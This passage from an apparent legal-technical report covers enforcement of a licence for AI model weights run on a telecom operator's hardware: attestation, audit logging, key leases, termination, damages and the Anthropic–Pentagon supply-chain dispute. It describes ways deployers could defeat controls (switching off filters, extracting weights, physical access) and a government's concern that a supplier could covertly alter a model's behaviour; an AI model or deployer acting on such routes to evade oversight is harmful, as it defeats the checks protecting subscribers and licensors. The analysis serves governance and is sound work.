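Ansari therefore rates the mechanisms again against different opponents, including a dishonest deployer (the organisation that runs the model). Each of the twenty mechanisms gets a rating against deployers with low, medium and high capability, and only 11 of the 60 ratings are "adequate". Output filtering is adequate only against the least capable deployer, because an organisation that hosts the model itself can switch the filter off. Attestation is adequate against a deployer of medium capability, which is probably the right level for a telecom operator.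 Against a state, 17 of the 20 mechanisms are inadequate and the other three are partial. Attestation is among the three, and falls short of adequate because a state might compromise the chip maker's signing keys or the attestation service.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements. As a modest check, a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two. The ratings also treat each mechanism separately, which understates what the telecom lab can do. If the measured software includes the filter, the request counter and the record-writing, the operator can't switch any of them off without losing the key, so they resist a dishonest operator about as well as attestation does.

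Ansari reviewed documentation from May 2026 and found no provider that issued a certificate with every output. That rating is starting to go out of date. Cohere's encrypted service, which is in beta, now returns an attestation certificate with each response, identifying the hardware, software and policy used to serve the request. Ansari's definition also requires the certificate to tie the answer to the question and the model's weights.

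### Confidentiality and oversight

The hardware that protects the lab's weights can also hide the prompts that an audit needs. Cohere can't read its customers' prompts and presents this as an advantage of its encrypted service. If a court ordered Cohere to hand over a customer's conversations, the company would have nothing readable to produce. It also couldn't show that a customer had broken its acceptable-use policy.

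Cohere can still see the name of the model, the timing of requests, the amount of data and how busy the system is. This information might support a suspicion of resale, but Cohere couldn't use it to distinguish a tracking request from a question about a billing error.

In the telecom operator's data centre, prompts pass through the operator's own applications before they reach the protected environment, so the operator can keep them but the lab can't. NVIDIA recommends leaving the logging of prompts and answers off by default, and its rules for the key-release log also exclude both. These defaults are sensible for protecting subscribers, but a lab that adopts them without considering audits will have an approved system that records no evidence of tracking, and will depend on whatever the operator chooses to store elsewhere.

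Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its strongest models prioritises oversight over confidentiality. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* applies the rule to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Google makes the rule contractual through its *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which counts as the customer's instruction to store data, regardless of the customer's earlier choices about how prompts and outputs are handled.

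Some customers won't agree to send their prompts back to the licensor. Kerner mentions reports from September 2026 that NVIDIA, Palantir and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed its retention policy. NVIDIA moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen kept Anthropic's models away from its proprietary cybersecurity work. Customers like these are among the likeliest buyers of a model that runs on their own hardware, so a licensor can't expect them to agree.

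The approved software can reduce this conflict by keeping evidence that neither company can read. It could encrypt each prompt and answer so that only an independent auditor can decrypt them. The encrypted file would stay in the operator's building, where the lab would never see it, and the auditor could open only the entries that an audit called for. Attestation makes this arrangement credible to both sides. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that outside auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. In the same way, a telecom operator could check published software to confirm that it logs prompts only for the auditor.

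This seems the best arrangement for the telecom licence, but it has drawbacks. Storing a year of location requests is dangerous, even if they are encrypted, and the auditor's key becomes a target for thieves and governments. The operator would also need a lawful basis for creating the file. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and considers it unsettled whether existing privacy law allows monitoring as detailed as enforcement needs. If the lawyers advise against it, the software could report only totals, such as the number of location requests without a valid court order number. The lab would then know that something was wrong, but the auditor would have to investigate the cause.

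### The limits of trusted hardware

Everything that attestation enforces depends on the chips and the approved software. NVIDIA and Cohere's *Security Model* both list side channels and physical attacks as remaining risks. NVIDIA also lists flaws in the approved software and a dishonest administrator at the key-release authority. Some of the low-level firmware is closed source, so outsiders can't inspect it for mistakes, although attestation shows that it is genuine and which version it is.

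Physical access is a bigger problem for the telecom lab than for Cohere. An attacker in a cloud data centre would have to be an intruder or a corrupt employee acting against the owner's wishes, whereas the telecom operator owns the building and can take as long as it likes. Age is another weakness because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, chips have some of their cryptography built in, so the owner has to replace the chip if a method becomes unsafe.

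The contract can answer each of these weaknesses with a duty:

| Weakness | Duty in the contract |
|---|---|
| Physical attack | Site security: locked racks, a record of who enters, and notice before anyone opens or moves a machine |
| Side channels | No other company's software on the same machines; prompt installation of the chip makers' fixes |
| Faults in the approved software | Operator reports faults; lab supplies patches; both meet deadlines |
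| Stolen signing key or dishonest administrator | Immediate notice of compromise; a stop to key release until the parties have investigated |
| Outdated cryptography in the chip | Replacement of the hardware by an agreed date |

NVIDIA's terms include duties of this kind. They state that "no technology is absolutely secure" and require customers to disclose what NVIDIA needs to know to ensure suitable security. A customer that stores copies of NVIDIA's attestation results for its own users must promptly tell those users when NVIDIA revokes one. The telecom lab should ask for a limit on the age of such copies, because a chip that NVIDIA no longer trusts could still pass a check against an old copy. The terms also contain NVIDIA's usual audit clause, so even a company that sells attestation relies on a contractual right to check its customers' compliance.

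Site security protects the lab well against burglars and rogue employees, because the operator has its own reasons to keep them out. It protects the lab much less if the operator's management decides to extract the weights, since a company willing to do that will also ignore a promise to lock the racks. An outside security firm can provide some protection by holding the camera footage and inspecting tamper-evident seals on the machines. Neither measure would stop the extraction, but the operator would have to explain a broken seal.

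Notice of compromise is urgent because a leak of the weights is permanent. Early notice still lets the lab stop releasing keys to other partners whose machines have the same flaw, and look for the stolen copy before it spreads. The deadline should therefore run from the operator's first reasonable suspicion. If it ran from the end of an internal investigation, the operator could delay notice for months.

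## Ending access by termination clause or expiring key

Once the lab has good evidence that the telecom operator is reselling access or tracking subscribers without court orders, it will probably want to cut the operator off. It can terminate the licence and, if the operator keeps using the model, ask a court to stop it. If the key runs on a lease, the lab can instead refuse to renew the lease. This is much faster, but it doesn't help the lab discover the breach, and the lab may itself be in breach if its evidence is wrong.

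### Termination under the contract

Termination usually starts with a written notice that describes the breach and gives the partner time to cure it. Under a 30-day cure period like NVIDIA's, the operator could keep reselling for 29 days, close the buyer's account on the last day and keep its licence. The lab can prevent a repeat by reserving the right to terminate immediately for a second breach. If the breach is unlawful tracking, the operator might claim to have cured it by dismissing the analyst and tightening its controls, so the licence should state that such a breach can't be cured.

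Unless the contract provides otherwise, American courts generally let a party end it only for a material breach, meaning one that deprives that party of much of what it bargained for. If one analyst searches for a former partner, that may not be a material breach if the company forbade such searches and acted quickly. The lab should therefore list in the contract the breaches that justify termination.

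When the licence ends, the partner must normally delete every copy of the model and have a senior employee sign a certificate of deletion. No inspection can prove that every copy is gone, but the certificate gives the signer a reason to check the backups first, and a knowingly false one could support a fraud claim. Encryption makes the lab less dependent on the certificate, because if the key-release authority destroys the only copies of the key, any encrypted files left on the operator's disks are unreadable.

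If the operator keeps using the model, the lab can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. The Supreme Court set out the federal test for a permanent injunction in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). MercExchange owned a patent related to online sales, and a jury found that eBay had infringed it. The appeals court thought that an injunction should nearly always follow. The Supreme Court disagreed and required the patent owner to show four things:

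1. It has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money would not adequately compensate for the injury.
3. An injunction is justified after weighing the hardship to each side.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

Federal courts have since applied the test well beyond patent cases. A state court hearing a contract claim may apply its own state's rules, but those rules usually involve similar questions.

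The lab would have its strongest case if the operator had extracted the weights, because money can't restore their secrecy once they are published. Resale is a weaker case, since a court can estimate the lost fees. Tracking causes serious harm that money can't undo, but the harm is to the subscriber. The lab would therefore have to show an injury of its own, such as damage to its reputation, and raise the subscriber's privacy as a matter of public interest. The operator would probably answer that its network maintenance depends on the model. A judge might then forbid only the location requests, which would give the lab what it most needs while leaving the model's other uses running.

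Licences often state that any breach causes irreparable harm, but judges don't have to accept this. In a separate opinion in eBay, Justice Kennedy was also wary of owners who threaten injunctions to extract high fees. A lab that had just asked the operator to pay double would look like such an owner.

A court grants a permanent injunction only after the lab has won its case. The lab can ask for a preliminary injunction earlier, on similar grounds, if it can show that it is likely to win.

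A licensor usually can't get a court to stop the US government from using a model after terminating its license. Federal law limits a copyright owner to compensation when the government infringes, and courts generally won't order the government to perform a contract.

### Refusing to renew the key

A key lease lets the lab stop the model without going to court, as it would otherwise have to. A wrong decision by the lab therefore hurts the operator immediately, and the operator has to go to court to get the model running again.

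To end access, the lab instructs the key-release authority to refuse the next renewal. The protected software requests a renewal, is refused, and keeps working until its current lease runs out. It must then stop answering requests and erase its key. The Agentic AI Foundation's article on the Weight Custody Manifest, which specifies a lease of this kind, points out that the team installing the model has to connect the expiry to the program that serves requests. Otherwise, the software could record that its permission has lapsed and keep answering.

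A decrypted model can run without the key, so the software should also clear the decrypted weights from memory when the key expires. The operator can't regain access by restarting the machine, because loading the model again requires the key. Expiry doesn't affect weights the operator has already extracted.

If an operator unplugs the network cable from a machine that depends on a lease, the machine can't renew the lease and the model stops. Unplugging the cable could defeat a kill switch, because a kill switch works by sending a command to the machine.

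The authority can also require fresh attestation at each renewal. This would detect a chip whose maker had revoked its certificate since the last renewal, but not misuse by an analyst.

A refusal to renew the lease stops every use of the model, including the lawful ones. The lab could limit the damage by issuing a separate lease for each machine. If the operator ran customer service on one machine and investigations on another, the lab could cut off the investigators and leave customer service working. The operator would have to keep the two kinds of work on separate machines, so the parties would need to agree on this before installation.

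### How much time a shorter lease saves

Let *D* be the number of days before the lab discovers a breach and *L* the length of the lease. If the lab refuses the next renewal as soon as it finds out, the breach can last at most

*T* = *D* + *L*

days. The worst case occurs when the software renewed just before the discovery, so that a full lease remains.

| Days to discovery | Length of lease | Longest possible breach |
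|---|---|---|
| 180 | 30 days | 210 days |
| 180 | 1 day | 181 days |
| 90 | 30 days | 120 days |
| 0 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 0 | 1 day | 1 day |

If the breach goes unnoticed for 180 days, cutting the lease from 30 days to one saves at most 29 days, about 14% of the 210-day total. Discovering the breach in half the time saves 90 days, even with the 30-day lease. For resale and tracking, the lab would therefore do better to use its money and bargaining power to get records and audits than a very short lease.

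Short leases matter more when the lab learns of a problem immediately. If a researcher publishes a way to extract weights from the operator's chips, the weights are at risk for up to a day under a one-day lease and up to a month under a 30-day lease.

The cure period can cancel most of the benefit of a short lease. If the licence obliges the lab to keep renewing for 30 days after it gives notice, the longest possible breach with a one-day lease rises from 181 to 211 days, slightly more than with a 30-day lease and no cure period. Without a lease, the operator can also ignore the termination. If a court then needed 60 days to issue an order, the breach would last 270 days, assuming the operator obeyed the order.

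A short lease lowers availability, because a failure of the key service can stop a model that nobody has misused. Suppose the operator has a 24-hour lease that the software renews only when it expires, and the key service fails for 36 hours. If the software renewed the lease just before the failure, the model works for another 24 hours and then stops for 12. If the lease expires just as the failure begins, the model is down for the full 36 hours.

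Renewing early reduces the problem. If the software renews a 24-hour lease every hour, at least 23 hours always remain when a failure begins, and the model stops for no more than 13 hours. A seven-day lease renewed daily would leave at least six days, so the model would keep running throughout the failure, but the longest possible breach would be 187 days rather than 181. The longer lease looks worthwhile for the telecom licence, since six more days of exposure matter little after six months of undetected misuse, and a long failure could interrupt the operator's service for a day or more.

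### Suppliers that disable their own software

Software suppliers were cutting off customers remotely decades before anyone licensed AI models. In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.*, farm-equipment dealers had leased computers and licensed software to run their businesses. When they stopped paying, the software supplier, ADP, deactivated the programs remotely. The dealers argued that this was unlawful and amounted to extortion. A federal court in Minnesota ruled against them in 1991 because ADP had a right to stop providing software to customers who had broken the contract. The Eighth Circuit affirmed in 1992.

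The case helps the lab if the operator has clearly broken the licence. Non-payment is easy to prove, but the lab would more often be acting on a disputed account of what an analyst did.

The dispute between the cosmetics company Revlon and its software supplier Logisticon shows the risk of ending access when the breach is contested. Revlon was unhappy with Logisticon's warehouse software and withheld payment. One night in October 1990, Logisticon dialled into Revlon's computers and disabled the software. Revlon said that two of its main distribution centres had to close for about three days, holding up some $20 million of deliveries. It sued, and Logisticon described its action as repossession. The companies settled, so no court decided who was right. But Revlon's losses were far larger than the unpaid bill, and Logisticon might have been liable for them if the shutdown was wrongful.

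Logisticon also entered its customer's computer to do this, which can raise a separate problem under computer-misuse law. In *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg* (1996), a federal court in California let a clinic pursue a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against a supplier accused of hiding disabling code in an update. A key lease carries less of this risk because the operator knows about the expiry from the start, its own machine requests the key, and the lab only declines to send one.

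The most detailed American rules are in the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a model law for software contracts that only Virginia and Maryland enacted. Section 816 covers electronic self-help, in which a supplier uses electronic means to enforce its rights after cancelling a licence for breach. The original version allowed this only if the customer had separately agreed to it and the supplier gave 15 days' notice describing the breach. It forbade self-help where the supplier had reason to know that it would seriously endanger public health or safety. In 2002, after both states had enacted the model law, the drafters amended it to ban electronic self-help altogether, so a supplier has to check each state's own text.

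A 15-day notice would remove most of the advantage of a one-day lease. The safety exception could matter even more to a telecom operator, because before turning anything off, the lab would have to find out whether the model helped route emergency calls.

The lab might argue that a lapsed lease isn't self-help. Section 605 of the same act lets a supplier build in a limit that automatically stops the software at the end of the contract's stated duration, if the agreement allows it. But the section doesn't authorise such limits as a remedy for breach. If the operator had bought access for one day at a time, with no promise of another day, expiry would fit section 605 fairly well. The operator in the telecom licence, however, has paid $10 million for a year, so a judge would probably see a refusal to renew the lease in the fourth month, prompted by an audit report, as a response to a breach,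 whatever the contract calls it.

Few licences will fall under this act, and several other states passed laws to protect their residents from it. But its distinction between expiry and punishment is a sensible guide to how a court elsewhere might view a refused renewal.

### When refusing a renewal is itself a breach

The lab has promised the operator a working model for the year. If the lab withholds the key without a right to do so, it breaks that promise, and a serious enough breach could entitle the operator to end the contract and stop paying.

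The lab could easily make this mistake in good faith. Suppose an auditor finds twelve location requests with no court order number, and the lab refuses the next renewal. Months later, the lab learns that courts had approved all twelve and forbidden the operator to reveal the orders. If the licence allows refusal only after an actual breach, the lab was in the wrong from the day the model stopped. If it allows refusal on reasonable suspicion, the lab was probably within its rights, but an operator would be reluctant to accept that term for a model its business depends on.

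The lab would breach the licence if it refused to renew the key during the cure period, even if the operator had misused the model, because the licence gives the operator that time to put things right. Refusing renewal over a failed attestation check with an innocent cause, such as a firmware update, would also be a breach unless the licence lets the lab suspend access while it investigates.

The lab may also cite a valid reason for ending access but act on a different one. American contract law generally implies a duty of good faith. If the lab ignored a minor breach for months and then cited it the day after the operator rejected a price increase, a court might find that the lab broke this duty.

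Continuing to renew the key also carries a risk. If the lab knows about resale but lets its service renew the key every day for three months, the operator can argue that the lab has accepted the resale. Contracts usually include a clause that a delay in enforcing a right doesn't waive it, and this clause is more important than usual when the lab's servers renew the key daily.

These disputes need a quick decision, because a model that stays off for a year while a court hears the case has in effect been terminated. The lab and the operator could name an arbitrator who must decide within a few days whether renewals continue while the case is pending. Unless the weights are at risk, the model should probably keep running, with location requests blocked, until the arbitrator decides.

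### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case of a licensor that could neither monitor its model nor turn it off. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Those partners accepted a looser usage policy than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

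The court described this policy as "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the software that produced them couldn't block a request. If the Pentagon had broken the limits, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it. It might then have had to bring its contract claim against a partner company rather than the Pentagon.

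In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on another military platform, and the Pentagon demanded a term allowing it to use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" wording. He met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or obtain Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which can require companies to supply the government.

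Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The Pentagon gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it expected to need months to replace a model it had just called a danger to national security. If a short lease had ended suddenly, the Pentagon would not have had that time.

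The designation rested largely on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary of war. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. Anthropic replied in an April filing, reported by Axios, that it had no such power. By August the California court could treat it as undisputed that Anthropic was unable to "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model and that a deployed model doesn't change by itself.

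The government then focused more on updates. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one, and the government argued that the company could secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into the replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before the military uses it, but testing may not find a well-hidden change. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued at a July hearing that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like a piece of hardware. The concern is reasonable, but the California court noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model.

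The memorandum also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation when speaking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Asking a supplier is one of the few ways a licensor without access to prompts can learn whether a customer is keeping to the licence, but the memorandum used the question as evidence against Anthropic.

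### The two rulings

The government had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in separate courts. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her case concerned section 3252 of the military code, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin held that Anthropic didn't fit that definition and that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public.

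Lin's evidence included the government's own conduct. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the model, which made little sense if he thought the company would sabotage it. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract that "we are very close here". The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer Mythos model. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but objected to the wider penalties.

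A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use, among other effects, according to the court's ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the law doesn't require a bad motive. They read "manipulate" as arranging or controlling skilfully, and "deny" as declining to allow. The ruling depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.

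The majority relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. It also thought the argument over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports that the majority responded to the lack of a kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber".

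The persuasive part of that answer is that a supplier with no kill switch can still end useful access slowly by withholding updates, since a military customer's model will be outdated within months without them. But nearly every software supplier has this power, so it seems a weak reason for singling out Anthropic.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and defended them in negotiations. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. The company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and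 being labelled a threat.

The wording partly supports each side. In the majority's favour, Congress wrote "any person" in the 2018 law where the older one has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But a supplier that enforces a published licence term has little in common with saboteurs and data thieves. Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better, and it avoids turning an ordinary licence dispute into a question of national security. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to different threats.

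Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling would have allowed. It less clearly justifies barring defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

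The two rulings are compatible because they interpret different laws, and the Washington court accepted Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. They disagree more directly about why the government acted. Lin found that the government was punishing public criticism, while the Washington majority found that it was reacting to a refused contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favor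 of the executive branch. The panel's decision leaves the exclusion in place until the full court acts.

### What a key lease would have changed

A termination clause would have done little for Anthropic, even if Anthropic had caught the Pentagon breaking the limits. The Pentagon had a working model that Anthropic couldn't shut off, a court would have been very unlikely to order the military to stop using it, and Hegseth had already threatened to force Anthropic to supply it. The Pentagon ended the relationship itself and kept the right to use the model while it looked for a replacement.

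A key lease would have let Anthropic enforce its two limits if it learned of a breach. It would also have made Michael's fear well founded, since the company could have stopped Claude during an operation by refusing to renew the key. The fact that helped Anthropic most in both courts was that it had no such control.

Under the Washington majority's definition, refusing a renewal looks like a clear case of denying the use of a product. Henderson's reading would probably protect a lease openly described in the contract, because it involves no deception. Lin might still have reached the same result, since an openly agreed lease is hard to call subversion by an adversary. But the government could have pointed to a concrete technical risk, and it would have been much harder for her to find that the government's concern had no real basis.

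A licensor that wants to sell to the Pentagon therefore has good reason not to hold the key alone. A key-release authority inside the government could run the leases and need the licensor's consent only for new versions. The military could then be confident that nobody outside the government would stop the model mid-operation. The licensor would keep some protection against theft by outsiders but give up nearly all its power to enforce a use term.

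The ruling matters less for the telecom licence, because the 2018 law deals with what federal agencies and their contractors buy and doesn't prevent a private operator from accepting a lease. An operator that sells services to the Pentagon might still ask whether using a model its supplier can switch off would put those contracts at risk.

### Customers that want to work disconnected

Governments outside the United States worry that an American supplier, or the American government, might cut them off. Google is addressing this with a sovereign cloud, which a local company operates under local law. 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, relays a trade-press report that Google plans to offer its Gemini models on Google Cloud Dedicated, its sovereign cloud product. Under Google's specifications, the local operator can keep the system running for up to 12 months with no connection to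 Google and can block updates in an emergency. Google hasn't given a launch date for Gemini on the service.

The 12 months apply to the cloud system, and Google may set different conditions for the model. If Gemini is to run for as long as the rest of the system, Google cannot control it with a daily or weekly lease, because the lease would have to last a year. If a breach went unnoticed for 180 days, access could then continue for up to 545 days after the breach, compared with 181 days under a one-day lease.

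A local key-release authority could reconcile some of these demands. It would renew a short lease from inside the customer's country, so the model would keep working if the connection to the supplier failed or a foreign government ordered it cut. The supplier could still ask the authority to refuse a renewal on grounds listed in the contract. The authority would have to be independent of the operator. It would also be subject to local law, so the customer's government might be able to order it to keep renewing. If the government is itself the partner, the supplier would have little chance of ending access without its consent.

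## Damages, liability caps and indemnities

Cutting off the telecom operator would stop further misuse, but it wouldn't compensate the lab for past misuse. For that the lab needs damages, the money a court or arbitrator orders one side to pay the other for breaking a contract. Damages can also give the operator a reason to obey the licence. The contract also has to settle who compensates outsiders, such as a subscriber whom an analyst tracked without a court order.

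A rule that serves one of these purposes well may serve another badly. For example, if the operator only has to repay what the lab lost, resale may still be profitable, because the lab won't catch every breach.

### Proving a loss

A loss is easy to prove when the customer has paid too little. Under the French developer Mistral AI's terms for models on customers' own hardware (2026), if an audit finds unauthorised use, Mistral may charge the customer any unpaid fees or require the customer to destroy unauthorised copies. A customer in breach also pays for the audit.

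These remedies suit a customer that has installed the model on too many machines. A telecom operator that tracks a subscriber has already paid its flat fee and has made no extra copy, so it would owe only the cost of the audit. Mistral's terms preserve its other legal remedies, but Mistral would have to prove a loss to get damages.

For resale, the lab can at least estimate its loss by arguing that the operator's buyers would otherwise have paid the lab's normal price. The operator would reply that some of them couldn't have afforded it. Damages under American contract law are normally based on the lab's loss rather than the operator's gain, so the lab might recover much less than the $2 million a year the operator earned.

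Losses from tracking are even harder to prove, because the lab would have to put a price on the damage to its reputation and show which customers left because of the operator's conduct. If the tracking never becomes public, the lab may have lost almost nothing that a court can measure.

The contract may also exclude losses that the lab could prove. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover its hosted services, exclude indirect damages, including "lost profits, business, contracts, revenue, goodwill". Such exclusions are common and protect both sides. A lab that copied this exclusion into the telecom licence would give up most of the damages it could claim for tracking.

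### Agreed damages and penalties

The parties can avoid much of this argument by fixing in the contract the sum owed for a breach, known as agreed or liquidated damages. The lab then has to prove the breach but not the loss. Courts limit the size of the sum.

American courts widely follow section 356 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, a summary of contract law. It lets a contract set damages in advance at an amount that is "reasonable in the light of the anticipated or actual ..." and of how difficult the loss is to prove. Courts won't enforce an unreasonably large sum, which the law calls a penalty. States have similar rules for sales of goods. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-718*, courts also consider whether the injured party could easily get an adequate remedy another way.

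The difficulty of proving harm from misuse therefore helps the lab, since it gives a good reason to agree on an estimate. But the sum has to look like one. If the licence charged $10 million for any breach, the licensee would owe as much for an analyst's single search for a former partner as for a year of resale, and a judge would probably call that a penalty. It would be safer to set a price per resold request and a separate sum for each subscriber tracked. The contract should record how the parties arrived at the figures.

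English law gives the lab more freedom to set the consequences of a breach in advance. In the leading case, Talal El Makdessi sold Cavendish a controlling stake in a large Middle Eastern advertising group and promised not to compete with it. He broke the promise and, under the contract, lost the last two instalments of the price. In *Cavendish Square Holding BV (Appellant) v Talal El Makdessi (Respondent)* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld these terms because a clause is a penalty only if the burden it imposes is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party". That interest can go beyond compensation. In a case decided at the same time, the court upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed a two-hour parking limit by almost an hour, because the car park's owners had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free for shoppers.

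The full judgment, published by The National Archives, discusses an older case that is closer to the telecom licence. The tyre maker Dunlop required a dealer to pay £5 for every tyre it sold below the list price. Dunlop lost nothing directly on such a sale, but undercutting could disrupt its whole distribution system, and the House of Lords upheld the clause in 1914. The lab could similarly argue that one unlawful search causes it very little loss, but that its acceptable-use policy would soon have no effect if partners could break it freely.

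Under the Cavendish judgment, a clause also isn't a penalty merely because it is meant to deter. When well-advised parties of similar bargaining power negotiate a contract, the court starts from a strong presumption that they are the best judges of what is legitimate. The telecom licence was negotiated between such parties, so the lab might prefer English law. However, an American court could refuse to apply it to two American companies with no link to England.

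The Supreme Court also held that the penalty rule covers only the consequences of a breach, not the price of the deal, and it treated the lost instalments as an adjustment to the price. The lab could apply this distinction by charging $12 million a year and refunding $2 million after a clean audit. Because the lab would already hold the money, the operator would have to sue to get it back. An American court might disregard what the contract calls the refund and ask whether losing it was really a penalty.

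### Caps and their exceptions

A liability cap is the most that one side can be required to pay the other. AI companies' standard terms usually set the cap at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, which would be $10 million for the telecom operator.

The exceptions matter more to a licensor than the cap itself. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) cover models that customers obtain through a reseller or cloud company, including models they run on their own hardware. The cap limits only what Mistral has to pay. Under the terms, nothing limits either side's liability for breaking the licence, the restrictions on use or the duty of confidentiality. The table compares these terms with three others.

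| Terms | Cap | What a customer risks by misusing the product |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hosted services | 12 months' fees, for both sides | Damages up to the cap; no cap on indemnities |
| OpenAI, services agreement, May 2025 version | 12 months' fees, for both sides | Indirect losses too, but only up to the cap unless the customer was grossly negligent or acted wilfully; no cap on indemnities |
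| NVIDIA, software licence | 12 months' payments for the product, for both sides; $100 if it was free | Unlimited damages |
| Mistral AI, models through a partner | 12 months' fees, for Mistral only | Unlimited damages |

NVIDIA and Mistral supply products that run on the customer's machines, and both leave the customer's liability for misuse uncapped. The lab should ask for the same. But NVIDIA's and Mistral's terms are standard forms, and an operator paying $10 million a year has the bargaining power to refuse unlimited liability.

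One compromise is a second, higher cap for a few serious breaches, such as extracting the weights. Bridge and colleagues advise customers to seek something similar when a supplier wants to cap its liability for copyright and patent claims. They reason that damages from such claims are unpredictable and can be very large, which is equally true of damages from stolen weights.

An exception for wilful misconduct, as in OpenAI's agreement, could cause a dispute over whose intention counts. The analyst meant to track the subscriber, but the operator's managers may have forbidden it. The licence should specify whether an employee's deliberate breach is treated as the operator's own.

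### What the operator expects to pay

The earlier calculation of how often the lab must audit assumed that the operator would pay the full $10 million once an audit found resale. In practice the lab may lose the case, or win and fail to collect everything. Suppose it claims the full $10 million cap, has a 50% chance of winning and collects 80% of what it wins. The expected sanction after discovery is then

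$10 million × 0.5 × 0.8 = $4 million

With a 60% chance that an audit detects the resale, the operator's position changes as follows:

| Audits | Expected sanction if the operator always pays $10 million | Expected sanction after litigation and collection | Gain from resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | $6 million | $2.4 million | $2 million |
| One year in four | $1.5 million | $0.6 million | $2 million |

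Yearly audits still deter resale, but only just. Resale now breaks even when audits take place in five years out of six, compared with one in three when the operator always pays in full. If the lab's chance of winning fell to 40%, the expected sanction would be $1.92 million and resale would be profitable even with yearly audits.

A larger agreed sum could make up for fewer audits, but with one audit every four years it would have to exceed $33 million. Even with yearly audits, it would have to be about $8.3 million to make resale unprofitable for the operator. If the lab's actual loss is around $2 million, that is more than four times the loss.

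Compensation and deterrence conflict when a contract sets damages above the lab's loss from a breach. The extra money makes economic sense because it offsets the breaches that the lab never catches or can't prove. An American court that compares the sum with the loss might still strike it down. An English court would be more likely to accept it, because the lab has a legitimate interest in preventing resale that is hard to detect.

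The lab can also improve its chance of collecting by having the operator's bank guarantee payment of any award. The lab would then collect the full award instead of 80%, and the expected sanction with yearly audits would rise from $2.4 million to $3 million. The operator would pay the bank for the guarantee, so it would probably want a lower licence fee.

### Indemnities and insurance

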